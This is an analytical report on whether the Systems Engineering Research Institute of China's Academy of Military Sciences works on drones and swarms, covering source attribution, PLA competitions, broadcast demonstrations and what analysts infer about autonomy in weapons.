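# Unmanned Systems and Swarm Research at the Systems Engineering Research Institute of China's Academy of Military Sciences

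## What is the institute, and which work can be credited to it?

The Systems Engineering Research Institute (系统工程研究院) is part of the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the highest research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Its known fields include communications, logistics, information security and the simulation of weapon systems. It is harder to establish how much it also works on drones and drone swarms, partly because little public information is available and partly because other Chinese bodies have almost the same name. Here "the institute" means the one under AMS.

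### Terms

An unmanned system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no person aboard, together with its control station and communication links. A swarm is a group of unmanned systems that coordinate without an operator steering each one. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) and large language models, treats decentralised decisions as central to swarms, with each aircraft adjusting to its neighbours' actions and to changes in its surroundings.

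The survey lists the consensus algorithm as one technique. In a simple version, each drone compares its heading with those of nearby drones, turns part of the way toward their average, and repeats. After enough rounds, the whole group flies the same course without anyone having ordered it. The survey divides the rest of the engineering into task allocation, communication architecture, path planning and formation control. A paper on any one of these is swarm research, even if its authors have not built a swarm.

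Cooperative autonomy is the ability of several machines to divide tasks, plan routes and adapt to losses with little or no human instruction. It is distinct from autonomy in weapons, which is the degree to which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. For example, ten drones might divide a search area among themselves and close the gap when one crashes, but still wait for an officer to approve every shot. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop an attack, but the machines do not wait for approval.

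PLA authors also write of intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), meaning war shaped by artificial intelligence and unmanned systems. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, the analyst Elsa Kania (2020) writes cautiously of Chinese weapons "described or advertised as" autonomous (自主) or intelligentized (智能化), and traces them to older Chinese strengths in unmanned (无人) systems and missiles. Her caution seems right, because an unmanned aircraft may have a pilot on the ground for the whole flight, and a manufacturer's description is poor evidence of whether a person or the weapon decides to fire.

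### The academy before and after 2017

AMS was founded in 1958 and for most of its history worked on strategy and doctrine (the internal guidelines on how armed forces are to fight). Its scholars drafted China's defence white papers, published a standard work, *Science of Military Strategy*, and studied foreign wars. It takes its tasks from and reports directly to the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University described this arrangement, and the reform that followed, in *China's "New" Academy of Military Science* (China Brief, January 2019).

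In July 2017 Xi Jinping told AMS to become a world-class research institution. Soon afterwards AMS took in six institutes from the PLA's former general departments, the central headquarters that an earlier round of reform had abolished. By Wuthnow's account these were the institutes for military medicine, chemical defence, defence engineering and military law, the Systems Engineering Research Institute, and the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (国防科技创新研究院, NIIDT). AMS's older, more theoretical departments became part of two new institutes, one for war and one for political work, which brought the total to eight. The CMC also put an engineer in charge of AMS, Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun, a former president of the National University of Defense Technology.

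AMS's technical side is now very large. Peking University's *军事科学院简介* (2021), a one-page introduction to AMS, reports that it has 25 members of China's two national academies of science and engineering, three large national science facilities, six national key laboratories and more than 200 lower-ranked laboratories. Its fields include information systems, equipment technology and engineering, as well as strategy, medicine and chemical defence. The page does not mention the institute.

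People at AMS suggested to Wuthnow that scholars still worked largely in their own communities, at various sites in and outside Beijing, and he found few examples of cooperation between institutes. That was in early 2019 and may have changed since, but it counts against treating AMS as a single laboratory where any drone project might belong to any of the eight institutes.

### What the institute consists of

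The institute's date of creation is uncertain. Wuthnow's article in China Brief places its entry into AMS in the months after July 2017, and by April 2018 it was co-sponsoring a research centre with the China Aerospace Academy of Systems Science and Engineering. Wuthnow writes as if the institute had existed before the merger and only changed its superior. That account may be too simple, because he says the same of NIIDT, which Kania says AMS launched. The two accounts could both be right if the reformers built new institutes out of older units.

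Another name recorded for the institute supports this a little. The database of China's defence industrial base kept by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) lists "Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering" (北京系统工程研究所) as an alternative name for the Systems Engineering Research Institute. The Beijing name ends in 所, which usually denotes a smaller unit than the 院 at the end of the present name. The Beijing body could therefore well be a predecessor or a component, though CASI only treats the two as the same body. It remains unclear which other units became part of the institute.

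The evidence on the institute's fields is better. In February 2019 PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, reported that the institute was sending more researchers to study the needs of frontline troops. Huang relayed this in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese military institute puts focus on 'urgent needs' of frontline troops*, and Military Periscope's *Researchers Seek To Bolster Military's Comms, Logistics Capabilities* (2019) carried a summary on 19 February. More than half of the institute's projects for that year concerned combat readiness. The institute also wanted to cooperate more with civilian bodies, and PLA Daily tied this plan to the specialities of the institute's "various research institutes, especially in areas such as telecommunications and logistics". The institute therefore seems to be an umbrella over smaller institutes whose fields include communications and logistics.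 The passage that Huang quotes does not give their names.

CASI adds two laboratories, both of which China classes as defence science and technology key laboratories. One works on the security of information systems, which fits the communications side. The other studies weapons and equipment systems, and its official English name is National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation. It would be a reasonable place to model swarms, but this is a guess based on its name. CASI also lists key laboratories for UAV technology, at Northwestern Polytechnical University, and for military underwater robots, at Harbin Engineering University, but neither belongs to AMS. The list is some years old, since it still has entries under the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA dissolved in 2024.

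It is unclear whether medical support work can be credited to the Systems Engineering Research Institute. The obvious candidate for such work is a medical equipment institute in Tianjin (卫生装备研究所). *美陆军卫生连装备编配分析及启示* (2016), a study by its researchers 张, 郭 and colleagues of how the US Army equips its medical companies, lists their employer as the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. CASI also places the unit under that academy, which has been a sister institute within AMS since 2017. But the paper predates the 2017 reform and CASI's entry is undated, so the unit may have moved to the Systems Engineering Research Institute later. A paper from after 2017 that lists the unit's affiliation would settle the question.

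### NIIDT and its research centres

NIIDT is the known home of research on unmanned systems within AMS. Kania writes in *Minds at War* that it includes research institutes for unmanned systems, artificial intelligence and "frontier" interdisciplinary technologies such as biotechnology and quantum technology. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, gives the same account in its *China Defence Universities Tracker*. The tracker's entry on AMS, in a copy hosted by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the Artificial Intelligence Research Center (人工智能研究中心), the Unmanned Systems Research Center (无人系统研究中心) and a centre for frontier technologies directly after NIIDT. The entry lists the Systems Engineering Research Institute elsewhere, as a separate subsidiary of AMS.

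That entry does not group its laboratories by institute, so the order alone would not prove that the centres belong to NIIDT. The attribution is convincing because the centres match Kania's description field by field, and because ASPI states that AMS pursues unmanned systems and artificial intelligence through NIIDT. The two sources are not fully independent, however, since Kania was on the team that developed the 2019 version of the tracker, as ASPI's relaunched *China Defence Universities Tracker* (2025) acknowledges.

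ASPI's entry lists no laboratory under the institute, whereas CASI lists two. The omission is weak evidence, because ASPI calls its tracker "extensive but not comprehensive" and warns that an entry may miss some of an institution's defence links. ASPI has recently updated the tracker monthly, but the release notes from June to November 2026 record no change to the AMS entry. So on the available evidence the two centres belong to NIIDT, but people at the institute may or may not also do some work on drones.

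### Names that look alike

English sources call the institute the System Engineering Institute, the Systems Engineering Institute and the Institute of Systems Engineering. This variation is a problem because at least one other body has a similar name.

The academy's institute is most easily confused with the Systems Engineering Research Institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), the state shipbuilding group. Their names end in the same seven Chinese characters, and CSSC's institute works on unmanned vessels, so a search for the academy institute's work on unmanned boats can easily turn up CSSC's instead. The air force also has an institute of systems engineering. According to CASI, it runs a key laboratory for simulating complex aviation systems, and ASPI credits its parent body with research on flight control, guidance and navigation, which are all close to drone work.

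| Name | Parent body | Is it the institute? |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Systems Engineering, AMS (军事科学院系统工程研究院) | AMS | Yes |
| Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering (北京系统工程研究所) | AMS, according to CASI | Probably, or a part of it |
| Institute of Systems Engineering, Air Force Research Academy (空军研究院系统工程所) | PLA Air Force | No |
| Systems Engineering Research Institute, CSSC | State shipbuilding group | No |
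| China Aerospace Academy of Systems Science and Engineering | Space industry | No, but a partner since 2018 |
| NIIDT (国防科技创新研究院) | AMS | No |

Some records omit the parent body. The research portal of Beijing Institute of Technology, a university with close ties to the defence industry, lists a "Systems Engineering Research Institute" among outside organisations in a research network and gives its type as "Unknown". This could be the institute or CSSC's institute of the same name. Without the paper the entry is based on, it can't be used as evidence for either.

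### The rule of attribution

In this report, a paper or machine counts as the institute's work if an affiliation line or official statement names the institute. The name "AMS" alone is not enough. A paper with authors from several bodies counts as joint work, and every body is named. The same would apply to anything from the centre that the institute shares with the China Aerospace Academy of Systems Science and Engineering. If an affiliation line reads only "Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering", the institute is the probable source, based on CASI's identification.

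The rule leaves out work that the PLA press credits only to AMS, some of which surely comes from the institute. Crediting the institute with work done elsewhere in AMS looks like a worse error. AMS has at least eight institutes, and one of the others, NIIDT, has a centre devoted to unmanned systems, so a drone credited only to AMS is more likely to come from NIIDT than from the institute. An affiliation line identifies the authors' employer, but it is not evidence that the institute paid for the research or that any PLA unit uses the result.

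ASPI credits AMS's research on unmanned systems to NIIDT, not to the institute. Its sentence about AMS research in technologies "including unmanned systems" opens with "Through the National Defence Science and Technology Innovation Institute", which is another translation of NIIDT's Chinese name. The same entry lists the institute as a subsidiary of AMS, but this does not show that the institute develops unmanned systems, because AMS has other subsidiaries.

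If ASPI had left out those opening words, the claim would still fail, but the work could be credited only to AMS, not to a specific unit within it. The AMS control system shown on television in 2023 can also be credited only to AMS, unless a source names the institute that built it.

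## What has the institute published on unmanned systems and swarms?

No paper on unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles or swarms yet meets the standard for crediting it to the institute. This conclusion is based on only a handful of candidates, and a single affiliation line could overturn it. The closest candidate is a rescue robot from 2020, which a later review credits to AMS as a whole. It is unknown whether the institute has published work on unmanned vessels or supply vehicles, or produced any patents or books on unmanned systems.

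### Rescue robots and casualty evacuation

Unmanned vehicles are an obvious choice for medical evacuation because carrying a wounded soldier takes several people and exposes them to fire. In *Research advances in search and rescue transportation systems and devices*, Ren, Cui and Ma (2025) compare Chinese and American equipment and report that the PLA still relies mainly on stretchers, ambulances and helicopters at the front. All three work at the PLA Medical School and the PLA General Hospital, so the review is not the institute's.

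In 2020, AMS reportedly developed a search and rescue robot that combines wheels for speed on flat ground with curved legs for rough ground. The robot is reported to be able to carry casualties in various simulated battlefield settings, but to have no navigation, search or first aid equipment. Someone therefore has to find the casualty, and an operator presumably has to steer.

It is uncertain whether the institute built this robot. The best lead is the affiliation line of a 2020 paper that Ren and colleagues cite, by Zhao Xinran, Su Weihua and Zhang Shiyue in a Chinese journal of medical equipment. The subject would suit the medical equipment institute in Tianjin, whose place within AMS after 2017 is unclear. If the paper lists the Tianjin unit under the Systems Engineering Research Institute, the robot counts as the institute's work, and other equipment from that unit probably does too.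 The paper's title mentions a simulation analysis of the wheels and legs, so the "simulated battlefield" may have been a computer model rather than a test ground.

Several other Chinese organizations work on the same problem. Beihang University and a Chongqing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences put a rescue platform on an all-terrain vehicle that an operator drives by remote control over a limited distance. The National University of Defense Technology has worked on suspension and path tracking for unmanned ground vehicles. Ren and colleagues compare vehicles including one from Nanjing University of Science and Technology that weighs 55 kg and carries 30 kg, too little for an adult casualty, and one from the machinery maker Sunward that carries 500 kg. They credit none of these to AMS.

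The most detailed test results are for a self-driving vehicle that carries casualties. *Design and development of a highly intelligent integrated device*, by Ren, Ma and colleagues, describes an 850 kg electric vehicle with an off-road range of 100 km. It can carry one seriously wounded person and two lightly wounded soldiers or medics. The researchers tested it on roads and rough ground, both driving itself and under remote control, and simulated 50 casualty transfers over 2 km. The median transfer took 8.47 minutes (about 14 km/h) when the vehicle drove itself and 13.26 minutes (about 9 km/h) under remote control. The vehicle also kept closer to the planned path when it drove itself.

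Reliability is harder to judge from these runs. The vehicle failed in 4% of self-driving transfers and in none under remote control. If each mode had 50 runs, that is two failures versus none, which is consistent with the reported P value of 0.50. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real problem. The harm from a breakdown with a seriously wounded person aboard could far outweigh the benefit of saving five minutes.

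The off-road result looks wrong. According to the abstract, the self-driving mode detected obstacles from further away than remote control both on and off roads, but the off-road figures are 29.00 m for self-driving and 30.78 m for remote control. Either someone swapped the figures or self-driving had an advantage only on roads, where it was about one metre.

The reported results for *Design and development of a highly intelligent integrated device* do not cover jamming, loss of satellite navigation or several vehicles working together, so they are evidence about self-driving but offer little about swarms. It is also unclear whether the institute helped develop the vehicle. Ren and Ma, who wrote the review, are hospital researchers, but several centres took part in the development. Identifying the employers of the other authors, who include Xu Youchun and Zhu Yuan, would settle whether the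 institute was involved.

Ren and colleagues wrote in their 2025 review that there were no reports of the PLA using unmanned ground vehicles for medical evacuation.

Unmanned supply is a plausible subject for the institute, since logistics is one of its known fields and a vehicle that brings casualties back could also take water or ammunition forward. However, no paper attributed to the institute supports this guess.

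### Swarm papers from other bodies

*Key technologies for autonomous cooperation of unmanned swarm systems in complex environments* (Xiang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) is easy to credit to the institute by mistake. One of the listed employers is the Beijing Institute of Electronic System Engineering, whose name differs by one word from the Beijing Institute of Systems Engineering, which CASI treats as another name for the institute. The other employers are Beihang, Tsinghua University and the National University of Defense Technology. AMS is not listed, so the paper does not count as the institute's work.

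The review by Xiang and colleagues is still a useful guide to the problem. They organise it around the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and discuss three difficulties for a swarm made up of different types of machine. Each machine sees only part of the scene, so the group has to build a common picture. The group also needs a way to make decisions that people can guide and trust. Finally, the machines have to coordinate their movements while conditions change and resources run short. One of the example tasks is searching an area jointly.

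The only paper here with a confirmed AMS affiliation, *Development of the intelligent unmanned systems of US military* (Zhang, Guo and Sun, 2024), comes from the academy's Strategic Assessment and Consulting Center rather than the institute. It reviews American programmes on land, at sea and in the air. Zhang, Guo and Sun attribute American progress to top-down planning, quickly turning technical advantages into military capability, developing equipment systematically, and closely linking new concepts with practical trials. They recommend the American experience as a reference for work in the field. The paper is evidence of what AMS analysts read and admire, but it contains no new machine or algorithm.

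No papers are attributed to the institute, so we can't meaningfully compare its original research with its reviews of foreign work. Among the near misses, the rescue robot and the casualty vehicle are original engineering, while Xiang, Zhang and their colleagues wrote reviews. A large number of such reviews would not show that there is a large programme to build swarms.

### How three drones divide a search

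The basic coordination problem can be worked through by hand. Suppose three drones must search three areas, one drone per area. The table gives invented flight times, in minutes, from each drone's starting point to each area.

| | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Drone 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Drone 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

A central planner collects all nine numbers and compares the six possible ways to pair drones with areas. The best plan sends Drone 1 to Middle, Drone 2 to North and Drone 3 to South, for a total of 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 minutes. Drone 1 does not go to North, its nearest area, because sending Drone 2 elsewhere would add more time. Checking every plan soon becomes impractical (ten drones and ten areas allow 3,628,800), but standard assignment algorithms find the best one without doing so.

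Now let the drones bargain by auction. Each drone offers its flight time for the nearest free area, and the lowest offer wins.

1. Drone 1 offers 2 minutes for North, Drone 2 offers 3 for North, and Drone 3 offers 5 for South. Drone 1 wins North.
2. Drone 2 now offers 7 for Middle, and Drone 3 again offers 5 for South. Drone 3 wins South.
3. Drone 2 takes Middle, the only area left, at 7 minutes.

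The total is 14 minutes, three more than the planner's. The auction went wrong in its first round, when Drone 1 took the area that required the least flying time for it. A round of trading can fix this. If Drones 1 and 2 swap areas, Drone 1 flies one minute longer and Drone 2 flies four minutes less, so the total falls to 11. In larger groups, swaps between pairs do not always reach the best plan, and every extra round takes time and radio messages.

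Suppose the drones follow the 11-minute plan and Drone 2 crashes on its way to North. The other two detect that its regular status signals have stopped, and they put North up for auction again. By then Drone 1 is at Middle, 4 minutes from North, and Drone 3 is at South, 9 minutes away. Drone 1 wins, finishes searching Middle and flies to North. If each search takes 10 minutes, it finishes searching North 27 minutes after take-off. If Drone 3 had taken the job, it would have finished after 34 minutes.

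A central planner would make the same choice if it still had contact with both drones. If the link to the ground fails and the drones aren't authorized to reassign work, no drone searches North. Drones that bargain can work without the ground station but must be able to communicate with each other. If Drones 1 and 3 lose contact, both may fly to North, which in a search wastes fuel but does little harm.

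*From animal collective behaviors to swarm robotic cooperation*, a review of swarm robotics, describes this trade-off in general terms. In a centralised swarm, the drones are arranged in layers, and each takes orders from a leader above it, with the ground station at the top. This makes the task algorithms easy to implement, but the swarm reacts slowly and copes badly with disturbance. In a distributed swarm, every drone makes its own decisions, which makes the group more robust. Hybrid designs sort the drones into groups and combine both methods. In the example, a hybrid design might have a planner set the first assignment and let the drones bargain only after a loss.

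Tests of real swarms have to measure more than flight time. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation*, collect measures that include search coverage, the time and information that cooperation requires, transmission delay and lost data packets. They find that unclear indicators and vague standards hold back swarm testing. These measures matter for assessing any paper that might later prove to be the institute's, because a simulation with perfect radio links could show faster reassignment than real drones could achieve.

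Chinese teams have tested this kind of coordination outside simulation. Zhao and colleagues list two trials from 2018, one in which 20 drones flew together autonomously and another in which drones divided tasks by rules modelled on wolf packs. They do not name the developers there, so it is unclear from their list whether the institute took part.

### Vessels, patents and Li Deyi's research

For work at sea, there is not even a near match like the rescue robot. The list by Zhao and colleagues includes a 2018 exercise in which 56 unmanned surface boats practised assembling quickly, keeping and changing formation, reassigning tasks and avoiding obstacles together. In a smaller trial that year, four boats worked on surveys, anti-smuggling patrols and pollution clean-up. Again, the developers are not named. CSSC has an institute with the same name, so the affiliation line on a paper about vessels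 would also have to name the parent body to show which institute was meant.

No patent or book on unmanned systems is yet firmly tied to the institute. Patents could add a good deal, since an engineering unit may patent a vehicle or a control method without publishing a paper on it. But patents list an applicant rather than an affiliation, and one filed in the name of AMS alone would leave the same doubt as the rescue robot about which part of AMS did the work.

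The academician Li Deyi's self-driving research may also count as the institute's work, but the dates of his affiliation are unsettled. A biography that names the institute as his employer would not be enough to credit it with his whole career. The institute's role has to be checked separately for each paper and for any vehicle he developed with a university or another military body.

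## What part does the institute play in competitions and demonstrations?

The institute co-hosted a 2024 contest for unmanned logistics equipment. This is its only known role in a PLA competition and its best-established link to unmanned systems. Other bodies run the best-known contests for ground vehicles and drone swarms. The systems shown on state television are credited to another organisation, to AMS as a whole, or to nobody.

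### All-Domain Support 2024

The institute and a unit of the Joint Logistics Support Force, the PLA's logistics arm, were to "jointly host" the first All-Domain Support challenge (全域支援-2024), according to a PLA announcement. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University summarises the announcement in a review of Chinese military contests. The announcement gives AMS as the institute's parent body, so this is not the shipbuilders' institute of the same name. The hosts wanted to find advanced unmanned equipment and get new technology into military logistics quickly. The challenge covered top-level planning, delivery by air, frontier technologies and "application models", which presumably means ways of using the equipment.

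The contest took place in August 2024. Vartanian, an analyst at the US Army War College, reports that ground vehicles and drones delivered supplies and evacuated casualties over difficult terrain. One of the drones, the Loong5, can carry 44 pounds (20 kg) and fly for up to three hours. Li Shiwu, a senior officer of the Joint Logistics Support Force, used the event to stress the growing importance of autonomous systems in logistics. Vartanian does not mention the institute, and neither account gives the entrants, the scoring or the winners.

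It is therefore unclear what the institute did as co-host. It may have written the requirements or judged the entries, which would be normal work for a research body, since the Army's own research academy sets the tasks for the Army's contest. It may also have done little more than lend its name. Co-hosting officially ties the institute to unmanned supply and evacuation, which its known publications do not, but it is not evidence that the institute built a vehicle.

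The Joint Logistics Support Force has also looked for such equipment at its own event, where hundreds of arms makers showed their products. SCMP's *China's military looks for new drones and intelligent vehicles for logistics* describes a drone carrying a "wounded soldier" on a stretcher and an unmanned fire engine. Equipment shown at such events can be years from entering service.

### Crossing Obstacles

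Crossing Obstacles (跨越险阻), the Army's competition series for ground vehicles, grew out of a 2014 contest held by the PLA's former General Armaments Department. Marcus Clay, an analyst at CASI, traces the history in *The PLA's AI Competitions* (The Diplomat, 2020). One purpose was to test how well autonomous vehicles cope with battlefield conditions. The Army's Equipment Department took over with the 2016 contest.

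That year 73 teams from 44 universities, institutes and companies entered. They met in Tahe, in the far north-east, from 6 to 13 September, and 22 went on to a final in Beijing that ended on 18 October. The finalists carried out missions in open country, searched an urban battlefield and moved loads through mountains. There were five groups. Army Recognition's *Chinese army to organize Unmanned Ground System Challenge Conquer Obstacle 2016* lists the PLA Military Transportation University and the machinery maker Sunward among the winners.

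The 2018 contest ran from 12 to 23 September in Beijing's Changping district and had 136 teams. *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* (2018), a blog post that cites China's defence ministry, counts 61 lead organisations, including 26 private companies and 11 research institutes. The post does not name the research institutes, so the Systems Engineering Research Institute could have been one of them. Clay adds that the teams used the test site of the Army's armoured forces institute, and that the tasks included reconnaissance, mountain transport and a joint blockade by air and ground vehicles.

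The Army postponed its 2020 contest to 2021. CSET's review includes the announcement of the fifth contest, in 2023, which had separate competitions for complete scenarios, new concepts and algorithms. The numbering fits if the count starts in 2014 and the postponed contest took place. None of these accounts mentions the institute or explains how the judges scored the vehicles.

### Unmanned Contention

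The Air Force Research Academy jointly manages the Air Force's swarm challenge, Unmanned Contention (无人争锋), with the Academy of Electronic Science of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics. Beijing Institute of Technology and Tsinghua University are among the supporting bodies. The first contest took place in 2018 at CETC's industrial park in Laishui, Hebei, and the second in Xi'an. Entrants develop swarm technology, and the winners' work reportedly gets priority in the Air Force's early-stage equipment research. Clay gives no scores or winners and does not mention the Systems Engineering Research Institute. The series probably continued, since CSET's list of more recent contests includes an "Uncrewed Supremacy" challenge with the same purpose.

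An "Institute of Systems Engineering" in this contest's documents would most likely be the Air Force's own.

CETC, an organiser of the contest, also develops swarms. In October 2020 the contest's social media account promoted a CETC swarm as China's first operational one. Clay suspects that some of the swarm's technology came from the contest, but thinks a firmer judgement needs more official information.

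### Later contests, and how judges score them

More contests have followed. CSET describes a 2023 challenge for unmanned boats and a 2025 challenge for groups of machines working together in the air, on the surface and under water. The organisers of the 2025 challenge promised to fast-track the best equipment into procurement. CSET's summaries do not name a host for either challenge. AMS is listed as an entrant in a 2023 Navy contest on recognising electronic and underwater acoustic targets, but no institute is named, and the contest was not about unmanned systems.

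CSET's review covers 14 challenges described in PLA documents from 2023 and 2024 and 18 described in news reports. CSET warns that these documents are a small fraction of those the PLA published, so the institute could well have played a part in contests the review does not cover.

Game of Huashan, a 2023 contest on countering small drone swarms, has the most informative rules. The tasks were precision strike, interception, joint encirclement and a face-to-face duel. The algorithms had to work from real-time target positions alone. Judges assessed how well the drones coordinated attacks on fixed and moving targets, adapted to an opponent and protected a key site. A high score would be evidence that the drones could coordinate, but not that they could find or recognise a target.

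In June 2026 the PLA held its first contest for small drones across all the services, Bee Shadow 2026 (蜂影2026), in Shijiazhuang. The Central Military Commission's equipment development and training departments hosted it, and the Army Engineering University ran it. 李 and 解 (2026), in *"蜂影2026"全军首届小微无人机创新运用挑战赛开赛*, report 69 teams from PLA units and four themes: flying, modifying, networking and managing the drones. In one event teams assembled, adjusted, transported and released drones against the clock, and in another they flew low through obstacles. The contest lasted three days, and 36 teams and individuals received awards for single events and 13 units received group awards, according to 李 and 解 (2026), in *"蜂影2026"全军首届小微无人机创新运用挑战赛闭幕*. The reports do not mention the institute or give the scoring. Much of the contest seems to have been about piloting and repair, so it is weak evidence about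 swarms.

Competition scores do not always support claims about autonomy. The 2025 rules for a national youth contest, from the national societies for aeronautics and ordnance (中国航空学会和中国兵工学会, 2025), had students operate drones and vehicles. Three of the five events counted hits and time, a race between groups of vehicles counted only time, and a supply event counted transport efficiency. A team that steered well by hand could therefore do as well as one whose machines made their own decisions.

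The second final, on 12 and 13 September 2026 in Shanghai, had 339 teams and 1,584 students from 157 schools and universities. *第二届全国青少年智能无人系统应用大赛总决赛举行* (Guangming Daily, 2026) lists a bureau of the Central Military Commission among the supervising bodies, but not the institute. In PLA Daily's *"智"汇青春 "志"铸国防* (2026), the organisers stress a shift from human control to intelligent control. Ground vehicles in the supply event found their own way over bridges and obstacles, but the article also describes a student using a joystick to attack a target that a teammate's drone had found.

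### The 2023 documentary

In August 2023, an official documentary marking the PLA's 96th anniversary showed a drone swarm and a helmet and glove that let one soldier control several machines. The National University of Defense Technology developed the swarm and AMS developed the helmet and glove, though it is easy to confuse who developed which. Global Times' *PLA unveils 'self-repairing' drone swarm, interactive AR tech* (2023) names both developers and quotes a researcher from each.

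The footage of the swarm showed fixed-wing drones of different types flying together, including some that take off vertically. According to the documentary, dozens of drones lost their communication and navigation links with the ground station one by one, then restored them using the anti-jamming algorithms of other drones in the swarm. The swarm then planned its own route, searched a wide area and guided loitering munitions (drones that circle until they attack) to a target. The developers reportedly trained the drones in millions of simulations and hundreds of real flights.

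This explanation is incomplete, because a drone that has lost all contact can't receive an algorithm from its neighbours. Either the drones could still communicate with each other after losing contact with the ground, or each drone already carried the spare algorithms and only needed a signal to switch. Both would be useful, but the test would have been much harder if the links between drones had been jammed too.

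The test is undated, and Global Times doesn't report how strong the jamming was or how many attempts failed. It's also unknown how much of the flight the researchers had scripted, or whether a person approved the strike.

AMS calls the helmet and glove the Integrated Intelligent Interaction System. The helmet projects information into the soldier's view, and the glove turns hand gestures into commands. The system works with machines including small hand-held rotorcraft, drones that flap their wings like birds, and tracked vehicles. The documentary reported trials in basic-level units and said a soldier could send drones to scout or attack.

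The machines need little autonomy if a gesture steers one vehicle directly, though a soldier would then struggle to control several. They need much more if a gesture assigns a task such as "search that building", because they have to do most of it themselves. Global Times does not say which kind of gesture the system uses, how many machines a soldier controlled at once, or how the system copes with jamming.

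The AMS researcher, Xie Xin, appears without the name of an institute. NIIDT is the likeliest home for the system.

### The 2026 broadcasts

On 25 March 2026, the military channel of CCTV News showed the Atlas drone swarm system. In the Global Times article *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, Liang (2026) calls this the first demonstration of the full process. Atlas consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. A still from the broadcast shows the launcher opening and releasing drones. The military commentator Wang Yunfei told Global Times that the system reflects rapid progress in algorithms for autonomous coordination and precise attack, but this is an interpretation that a picture of a launch can't confirm. The article does not cover the jamming the drones faced, the commands people gave or the amount of rehearsal.

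Liang describes Atlas only as "domestically developed". The article does not credit CETC with Atlas, although most of it is about CETC's views on swarms. CETC is still an obvious guess, because its Academy of Electronic Science had already tested a swarm launched from a truck. The video of that earlier test is another reason for caution, because even with footage from the drones' cameras as they closed in on mock targets, TWZ's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm* could not establish whether the drones worked at night or whether the PLA had the system in service.

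Other broadcasts reportedly showed about 200 drones controlled by one operator in January and a group of coordinated robot dogs in March. It is unclear who developed either system.

### Five criteria for judging a swarm

On 6 September 2026, CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute warned in an article that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. It proposed five criteria, and Liang reports its assessment of Chinese progress on each.

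| Criterion | Progress, according to CETC | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of similar drones recover from losses, broken links and interference | Mixed swarms of air, land and sea machines where an enemy blocks communications |
| Situational awareness | Drones combine their data to locate targets and see through camouflage | Small targets against cluttered backgrounds |
| Planning and decision-making | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan routes and reassign tasks | New tactics against an opponent who adapts |
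| Mission execution | Swarms deploy quickly and cover every step from reconnaissance to damage assessment | Joint work between different machines and services |
| Learning | Swarms improve through trial and error instead of following a fixed program | Fully autonomous learning during operations |

The criteria are more useful than the assessment, which comes from a group that builds swarms. In Liang's account, no test results support the assessment. The warning about hype is more credible because it could hurt CETC's own business, though complaints about "overlapping projects" may also be aimed at competitors. By these criteria, the Atlas launch is evidence of quick deployment, which is one part of mission execution. The 2023 swarm test is relevant to survivability and, if the search was as autonomous as the documentary claimed, to planning.

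In *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020) quantify a swarm's survivability. They first estimate each drone's influence from how many links it has and how much the network degrades without it. They then convert the influences into shares S that add up to 1, and calculate D = −Σ S ln S. D is highest when all drones have equal influence, which for 100 drones gives ln 100, or about 4.61. If most messages pass through a few drones, D is lower, and an enemy can break up the swarm by shooting those few down.

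In their simulation of two 100-drone networks, the one with the higher D (4.49 against 4.41) kept more drones connected under both random and targeted attacks. Two networks are a very small sample, and D can mislead. Drones linked in a ring are all equally important, so the ring gets the highest possible D, but losing two drones on opposite sides cuts it in half.

Liang and colleagues at the Air Force Engineering University also found that China had almost no standards for testing how autonomously a swarm cooperates. Teams mostly built test environments around their own algorithms and scenarios, so their results were hard to compare. This may have improved since 2020, but CETC was still asking for common standards and more realistic drills in September 2026.

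## What do analysts infer about autonomy in weapons, and how well supported is it?

No analyst is known to have tied the institute to a weapon that chooses its own targets. Outside studies support the broader claim that the PLA and Chinese industry are working hard on drones that coordinate with one another. The evidence that China would let those drones decide on attacks is much weaker, because most of it concerns flying, navigating and sharing tasks, which a swarm can do while a person picks every target.

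*PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study from the US research organisation CNA, addresses the subject most directly. It draws on Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024 about how the PLA might use swarms. Ditter mentions AMS twice but never the institute. Such writings are good evidence of what Chinese authors want from swarms but poor evidence of what the PLA has bought, and an author who describes a future war may be making a forecast, a proposal or a bid for funds.

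### What "autonomous" covers

CETC, the state electronics group, claims that one person can now control a swarm of 96 drones. In a 2026 video from Chinese state media, CETC engineers also say the drones can finish the mission together even with "zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026).

One can infer little about who picks the targets from the number of drones alone. Suppose all 96 drones carry warheads and the operator needs ten seconds to look at a picture and approve a strike. Approving every attack separately would take 16 minutes. If the drones must all strike within a single minute, the operator has about 0.6 seconds for each, which is too short to make a real decision. So either the attack takes longer, or the operator approves targets in batches (every launcher in this field, say), or the drones choose. CETC's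 claim is compatible with any of these, and also with a swarm in which only a few drones are armed.

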